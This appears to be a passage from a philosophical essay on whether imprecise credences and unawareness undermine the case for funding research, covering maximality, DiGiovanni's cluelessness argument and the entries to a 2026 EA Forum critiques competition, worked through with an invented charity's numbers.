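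Bradley and Steele think that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence but that imprecise credences can be rational. They reconcile these views by preferring the maximality rule to rules like gamma-maximin. Maximality sometimes permits people to pay to avoid evidence, but they prove that it never requires them to, and they cite earlier results showing that no other rule for imprecise credences does better.

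This defends the rationality of imprecise credences better than it defends research. Under the maximality rule, the bettor may find out which urn it is or pay not to know, and the charity may commission the study or refuse it. The rule therefore gives a funder no reason to prefer the study.

Another solution is to commit in advance. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, values information by the best plan someone could adopt before seeing it. One such plan is to ignore the result, so under the cautious rule the value cannot be negative. The charity could promise to run the programme whatever the study finds, and the study would then be worth exactly 0 to it. But once the charity sees the result, following its own rule will mean stopping the programme, so this only works for people who can stick to the plan.

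### Consequences nobody has thought of

So far, everyone in these examples could list what might happen, even if the probabilities were vague. Real people also fail to think of some possibilities, which economists and philosophers call *unawareness*. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) proved that information can then leave a person worse off on average, even if she has correct probabilities for everything she is aware of and understands her options. This happens because people misread what their changing awareness reveals. Suppose a surveyor mentions flooding only at sites that flood. A buyer who hears no mention of flooding could infer that her site doesn't flood, but not if she has never thought of floods.

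Someone can also suspect that she is missing something without knowing what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such a person. In its account, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \big(1-\xi(a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)] + \xi(a)\,v^*$$

where $\xi(a)$ is the chance that the action leads to a discovery that her present beliefs cannot explain, and $v^*$ is her guess at how good or bad that would be. Research presumably has a higher $\xi$ than most actions, since making discoveries is its purpose. If a project has a 10% chance of such a discovery, and $v^*$ could be anything between −1,000 and +1,000, the second term is anywhere between −100 and +100. Nobody can estimate $v^*$ by studying the possibilities in the model, because it stands for the ones that are not there.

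Anthony DiGiovanni has used unawareness to argue that people who care impartially about everyone, in every time and place, have no grounds for preferring any action to any other. He made the argument in a series of essays, to which DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resource guide*, gives an index, and restated it in June 2026 in three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
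2. If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this ideal self to favour either action, or to rate them equally.
3. Our picture is in fact that coarse for every pair of actions.

He does not conclude that all actions are equally good or that nothing matters. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, and that unawareness is much less of a problem in ordinary life, where we understand the mechanisms or have a long record of similar cases.

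Many people reply that if we know so little, we should do more research. DiGiovanni groups research with saving money and gaining influence, which also look useful whatever turns out to be true, and he applies his argument to all three. In one of his examples, someone spends an evening thinking about which interventions would survive his argument, rather than about virtue ethics. This changes which strategies come to mind later, and she ends up trying something worse than she would have done by default. He says this looks like nitpicking only because we privilege the intended effects and imagine our future selves as "perfectly coherent extensions of our current selves".

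A grant to study nematodes would have larger side effects than an evening's thought. It might draw a biologist away from malaria research, or convince a government to drain a wetland. For the invented charity, free knowledge of the sign had an expected value between 202 and 304 across the range of probabilities. If the study's unforeseen effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the range becomes −798 to 1,304, and the maximality rule permits skipping the study. Unforeseen harm of about 300 units would outweigh the value of the knowledge on every probability in the range.

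### The 2026 critiques

In summer 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran the *Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (EA Forum, 2026) for essays challenging particular premises of DiGiovanni's argument, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures. It drew 76 essays. The three judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave the top essay $2,500 but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds (Aldred, 2026, *Results*). DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own argument, though the other two judges reached the same decision.

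*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum comment from that August, makes the objection closest to the question of research. The commenter accepts imprecise probabilities but finds it absurd that we could be clueless about learning itself. If we could in principle reach a state in which some choices were clear, it would be strange if trying to get there were no better justified than acting at random. The commenter concedes that learning always takes some resources and can go wrong, but sees no reason why it should go wrong more often for impartial altruists than for anyone else, and asks whether some mixture of learning and resting could at least beat doing only one of them forever.

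The intuition is strong, but the comparison with other people doesn't fully address DiGiovanni's point. A chess player studies openings to win more games, and the effects of her studying on the next century are irrelevant to that goal. An impartial altruist, by definition, counts those effects too. So the same evening of study can be clearly worthwhile by the chess player's standard even if its value is unclear by the altruist's.

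*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a competition entry by a forum user called jc, bases its argument about learning on trust. If a researcher we have good reason to trust has studied evidence we cannot see and reports that option A is better than B, we have a reason to prefer A, just as a patient has a reason to follow a doctor's advice without repeating the doctor's studies. We can defer to our own better-informed selves in the same way. Suppose we can either choose A now or learn first and then choose between A and B. Whatever we learn, A is still available, so our later self will choose something it considers at least as good as A. We can know this in advance without knowing what we will learn.

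Deferring to one's later self has some formal support. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) proves that people with imprecise credences defer, in a sense the paper defines, to the credences they would have after learning which of a fixed list of possibilities is true. But when we are unaware of some possibilities, the important discoveries are not on the list. The entry makes the same criticism of a related theorem, that an option is already better now if it would be better whatever we learned. The entry relies instead on the point that the later self can still choose A.

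jc attaches two conditions to the argument. Learning must not remove any options, and it must not have consequences of its own that are large enough to swamp the comparison. DiGiovanni denies that anyone can know the second condition holds. So the entry shows that learning would be worthwhile if its side effects were small, which he may well accept, and leaves open whether they are. jc also notes his admission that people with much more evidence and better concepts could probably compare some actions, although he thinks that state is very hard to reach.

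Magnus Vinding, whose entry shared second place, objects to the maximality rule instead. Under that rule, a single probability in the set that favors the other option can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees. One measure he suggests is the gap between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. He thinks research to refine our estimates may do well on such a measure.

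The charity's numbers bear him out, up to a point. The next table compares each option with not acting, which is worth exactly 0.

| Option | Range of expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | −100 to 102 | 0.01 |
| Learn the sign, then choose | 202 to 304 | 5.0 |
| The same, with side effects from −1,000 to +1,000 | −798 to 1,304 | 0.24 |
| The same, with side effects from −1,500 to +1,000 | −1,298 to 1,304 | 0.002 |

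A score above 1 means that the ranges do not overlap. If the side effects could be as good as they could be bad, research keeps a modest advantage, whereas it would have none under the maximality rule. But the advantage almost disappears if the worst side effect is somewhat worse than the best one is good, and nobody knows where these ranges end. One judge similarly objected that the edges of our ranges are too fuzzy for us to say even to what degree one option is better.

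The essay that won first prize accepts imprecise credences but still justifies some preferences by letting people choose at random. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one probability in the set and 0 under another, B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and C is worth 4 under both. The maximality rule permits C, because neither A nor B is better than C under both probabilities. But tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 under both, which is better than C. In general, we can rule out any option that is not best under at least one probability, because some mixture of the others will be better. To find an option that isn't ruled out, we can ask which is best under the probability we would give if forced to name one.

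This limits cluelessness, but it does not favour research in particular. If a study is like C, with modest value under every probability assignment but never the best, the argument rules it out. One judge also doubted that being best under a single assignment is a strong reason to choose an option, since the same option may be terrible under another.

The other second-place essay defended *bracketing*, in which we ask which option is better for each person and ignore anyone for whom we cannot tell. The essay moved one judge towards this version of the idea, but the judge doubted that it would guide many decisions. Bednets seem good for some people in the distant future and bad for others, and the balance is still unclear. Bracketing probably supports research even less than it supports bednets, since it is hard to name any person or animal that a study of nematode welfare would definitely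 benefit.

### A sound ranking and a reason to fund

The argument for studying the top-ranked uncertainty depends on the claims that the ranking is sound and that a sound ranking is a reason to pay for that study. Either claim could be true without the other.

Someone who is clueless about how to act can still accept that a ranking of uncertainties is sound. Iskandar recommends calculating the value of information separately for every probability in the set and reporting the lowest and highest results. For the invented charity, the sign came first at every probability between 40% and 60%, so the ranking passes this check. Knowing the sign was always worth at least 202 units, so a study that costs 100 is worth buying at every probability, but whether one that costs 225 is worth buying depends on which probability the analyst picked.

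But this range does not show what the information is worth to someone who makes decisions with the whole set of probabilities. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the chance that it is in the left one is anywhere from 10% to 90%. On any single probability, knowing where the prize is would be worth at most half the prize, because one could already pick the likelier box. Under gamma-maximin, knowing is worth 90% of the prize, because neither box guarantees more than a 10% chance. If the chooser may toss a coin to pick a box, knowing is worth half the prize. The value of information can also fall below the range. On every single probability, the nematode study is worth between 0 and 9.5 units, yet the cautious charity that cannot hold itself to a plan loses 1 unit by commissioning it.

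So the second claim needs more than a ranking. The funder must have a decision rule under which the answer would improve her choice, the study must be able to produce the answer, and its side effects must be small enough, or well enough understood, not to outweigh the gain. A sensitivity analysis normally tests none of these conditions. It usually assumes that learning happens outside the model, costs nothing, and has no consequences except a better decision.

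How serious this is depends on the funder's goal. The manager of the crane refuge wanted more young birds on one refuge, so he did not need to consider how a fly experiment might affect the world centuries later. A ranking gave him a reason to run the experiment. Grilo counts the welfare of every sentient being, so DiGiovanni's objection applies to his research proposals as much as to his advice about beef. Because Grilo uses precise probabilities, he can answer with a best guess that research does more good than harm, but that guess is another input nobody has measured.

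DiGiovanni himself suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where major surprises have been more or less frequent, to see which methods still work despite them. He also thinks it is a virtue to be clear about why we do what we do. Such reasons for research do not depend on adding up all the consequences. Someone who funds soil biology out of curiosity, or because she thinks people owe it to animals to find out what farming does to them, can still use a ranking to decide which study to fund.
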